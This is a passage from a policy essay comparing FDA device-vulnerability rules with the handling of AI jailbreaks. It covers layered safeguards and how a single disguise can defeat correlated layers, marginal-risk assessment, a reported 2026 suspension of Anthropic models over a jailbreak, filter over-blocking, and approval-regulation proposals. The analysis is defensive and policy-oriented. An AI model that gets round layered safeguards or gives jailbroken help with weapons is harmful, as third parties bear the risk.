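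This principle is arguably more useful for general-purpose models than for pumps. People constantly find new jailbreaks, and a developer that treated them all as emergencies would have little time left for the dangerous ones. The principle works only if the developer investigates what each jailbreak lets people do, which takes longer than counting how many requests the model refused.

#### The duty to act does not wait for a victim

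The argument for acting early is stronger for mass harm than for any single device, because the first recorded case could be the catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) includes the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

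Those launches were weak evidence of safety. Nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 28%, with 95% confidence. Counting all 24 of the shuttle fleet's earlier flights lowers that bound to about 12%, which is still a very high risk for a crewed spacecraft.

### Where AI differs, and how far the rules can adapt

#### There is no complete fix within 60 days

A rule that required immunity to jailbreaks would put every advanced model in permanent violation. FDA accepts that medical devices "cannot be completely secured" and does not require them to be. Its definition of remediation includes compensating controls that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and it allows that such a control may sometimes be a long-term solution.

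Anthropic said it had a similar aim for Fable 5. It wanted to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to shut down successful ones quickly. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that several layers of safeguards make a system more robust than a single layer does.

The benefit of layers is easy to overestimate, because a disguise that gets past one safeguard may well get past the next. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if an attack that gets past the first has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, 2.5% get through, which is 25 times as many. Testers therefore need to attack all the layers together. The developer also needs to decide beforehand what result is acceptable, for example that a skilled team fails to find a universal jailbreak in two weeks.

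#### The harm falls on third parties

FDA's definition of patient harm would not cover the victims of a biological attack, but the wording is easy to change. The 2016 guidance starts from ISO's broader definition of harm and then narrows it to patients.

Consent is a harder problem. A pacemaker patient gets the benefit as well as the risk, and could discuss Abbott's firmware update with a doctor and decline it, but a stranger who might die in an attack has no such choice. This is a reason to accept less risk to third parties than patients might accept for themselves, and to give someone other than the developer a say in how much is acceptable.

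#### Severity depends on what else is available

An answer from a jailbroken model matters only if it gives an attacker something they could not easily get elsewhere, and Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. One response is to assume the worst case at first, as FDA allows for exploitability, and relax the restrictions if tests show that the answers add little to what attackers can easily get elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's experiment with novices writing laboratory protocols shows that such tests are possible, though they take much longer than trying prompts.

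Comparing a model only with its competitors can also mislead developers. Suppose five companies release models that all give the same dangerous help. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk because the other four are available, even though the five together have made an attack easier. A developer should therefore compare its model with other AI models to see whether its own fix would make much difference. It should also compare the model with what people could find without AI, to see whether the industry has a problem that companies need to fix together.

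#### A general-purpose model has no defined essential performance

A pump manufacturer knows which function it must protect, but a language model may write poems, check software and answer medical questions, and no single list of essential functions would suit all of these uses. A company that sells a product built on the model can define that product's purpose, as with the clinical assistant. The developer of the underlying model can instead list what the model must not do, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon.

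Such a list is only a partial substitute, because a new ability may create a danger that nobody has listed. The developer would have to review the list for each new model and whenever it gives an existing model new tools.

#### Nobody can recall downloaded weights

The developer cannot patch or monitor copies that people have already downloaded. Many patients also went without Abbott's firmware update, but their doctors knew which patients to contact. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can work with distributors to stop further downloads, and perhaps with hosting companies to monitor some uses. Neither measure affects a copy on someone's own computer.

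FDA's postmarket procedure is therefore of little use after release, so the risk has to be assessed beforehand. The developer should assume that attackers will remove the model's refusals and ask whether the risk would then be acceptable. If not, compensating controls may still exist outside AI. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack and that interventions further downstream may be stronger. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences. But the AI developer does not control those companies, so it would be relying on a safeguard it cannot test or repair.

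### What an excessive response costs

FDA's principle is that an interim control should not create more risk than the vulnerability did. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a useful test of that principle for AI. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for everyone late on 12 June. SiliconANGLE cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's jailbreak had alarmed the department.

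*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models were available again by 1 July, with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The episode took less than three weeks, well within FDA's 60 days. But every legitimate user lost access in the meantime, presumably including organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, the suspension denied attackers almost nothing. The government published no assessment that would let outsiders check Anthropic's claim.

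Permanent safeguards also block legitimate requests. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and about 50,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 500 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The blocked legitimate requests might include some from a nurse asking about a fatal dose or a programmer testing a company's own server. Blocking that many may be justified to prevent help with a pandemic virus, but it would be unreasonable to do so to prevent insults.

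Work on attacks can also take attention away from more common harms. Suppose the clinical assistant reads 50,000 letters a year and makes a dangerous suggestion in 0.2% of them, or 100 letters, with no attacker involved. At a success rate of 70%, attackers would have to send about 143 poisoned letters to cause as many. A filter that searches only for hidden instructions would miss these 100 errors, but the separate allergy check would catch dangerous suggestions that involve an allergy, whatever the cause. If two fixes work equally well against an attack, the company should choose the one that also prevents accidents.

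### How much evidence should come first

Researchers disagree about how much evidence of harm governments should have before they restrict AI. Kapoor and colleagues want the debate to focus on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. They wrote about models with downloadable weights, but the idea applies more widely.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They emphasise that the incomplete studies may still be correct, but do not provide enough evidence that open models increase the risk.

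The framework can favour intervention. When Kapoor and colleagues tried it out, they found low marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. Open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and there were already victims.

A finding of no observed abuse can quickly become outdated. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated searches for software vulnerabilities with open models. By November 2026, the NCSC was attributing cheaper attacks partly to capable open models. The attackers had newer models, so the original assessment may have been right at the time. But a company that releases weights because of a low risk estimate cannot withdraw them when the estimate changes. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge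 that the framework does not cover unforeseen risks or weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

Casper and colleagues discuss a related article in which Bommasani and 16 others argue that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. A good argument for this is that a restriction based on a mistaken fear can outlast the fear, and that open models benefit research and competition.

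Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and unprecedented harms have no record. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that any particular request is unjustified.

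Their proposal is more moderate than this criticism might suggest. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 examples of such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and incident reports.

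In February 2025 they found that the United States had adopted almost none of these. Since then California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, also supports developer reporting that would generate evidence about risks.

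The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and red-teaming, though Casper and colleagues complain that it left the role of regulators vague. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

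FDA's procedure contains both process rules and substantive ones. The process rule, to assess every reported vulnerability and document the reasons, would be reasonable for all three AI cases. The requirement to fix or withdraw a product is substantive. For the clinical assistant, the researcher's trials provide enough evidence to require a fix or withdrawal. For the biological jailbreak, the evidence supports temporary restrictions while someone measures how much the answers help, but not a permanent ban on the model.

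Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from FDA on what to do when no data exist. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they write that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions", and they conclude that policymakers should not act on such estimates. FDA has similar doubts about past data, but it still expects manufacturers to act on the basis of exploitability and severity.

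FDA's conclusion is sound for a pump, because someone has demonstrated the attack and the harm from an overdose is well understood. It is weaker for a catastrophe in which every step is speculative. The biological jailbreak falls between the two, because the researcher has shown that the model will answer but not that the answers would enable an attack.

### An FDA for AI

Several prominent people want an agency to approve advanced models before release. Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, has called for this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like regime for widely deployed AI to Congress in 2023. On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a proposed law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent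 safety testing before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems.

These proposals generally refer to FDA's approval of new drugs, not its handling of device vulnerabilities. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as rules under which a company cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until experiments have shown to a regulator's satisfaction that the product is safe.

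Supporters argue that this changes what companies are willing to do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that drug companies must produce evidence to enter the market, while large technology firms can treat fines as a budget item. For example, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that must publish a safety framework.

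Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* uses Clark Stanley, who sold a liniment as snake oil, as a historical comparison. In 1916 a government bureau tested the liniment and found it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley was fined $20. The case supports independent testing of AI companies' claims about their products. It is less relevant to jailbreaks, where the public needs protection from some customers as well as the seller.

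Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that advanced AI is a poor fit for the conditions approval regulation needs to work. Drug regulators deal with a clearly identified molecule and a company that is hard to hide. They know many likely side effects, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often these occur. With advanced AI, it is difficult to say what the regulated product is, many organisations may contribute to it, and some harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval outright, but they think regulators would first need better tests and more experience with other forms of AI regulation.

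FDA's device security rules are a better model for handling uncertainty than its drug approvals, because the agency designed them for cases where nobody can estimate a probability. The device rules do not solve the problem of defining the product.

Libertarian critics object to giving any agency a veto. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that requiring approval would lead to political favouritism, legal uncertainty and industry capture of the regulator. It was even more critical of how the government handled Fable 5, because an established agency would at least have had to give technical reasons and allow appeals. It therefore wants Congress to set clear limits that apply only to significant risks. Supporters of strict regulation could agree with much of this, since a published procedure for classing jailbreaks would protect developers from arbitrary decisions and also protect the public when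 developers underestimate risks.

There are also options between approval by a government agency and no approval. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might soon converge on a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under government supervision. Such a body could probably hire technical experts and revise its tests faster than a government agency, but it would need protection from the influence of the companies that funded it.

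Any of these bodies would need a procedure for problems found after release, because a new jailbreak may work on a model that passed every earlier test. Carpenter and Ezell note that FDA can require further studies of an approved drug, collect reports of side effects and take the drug off the market. A regulator that had approved a model with downloadable weights could still order studies and collect reports, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.
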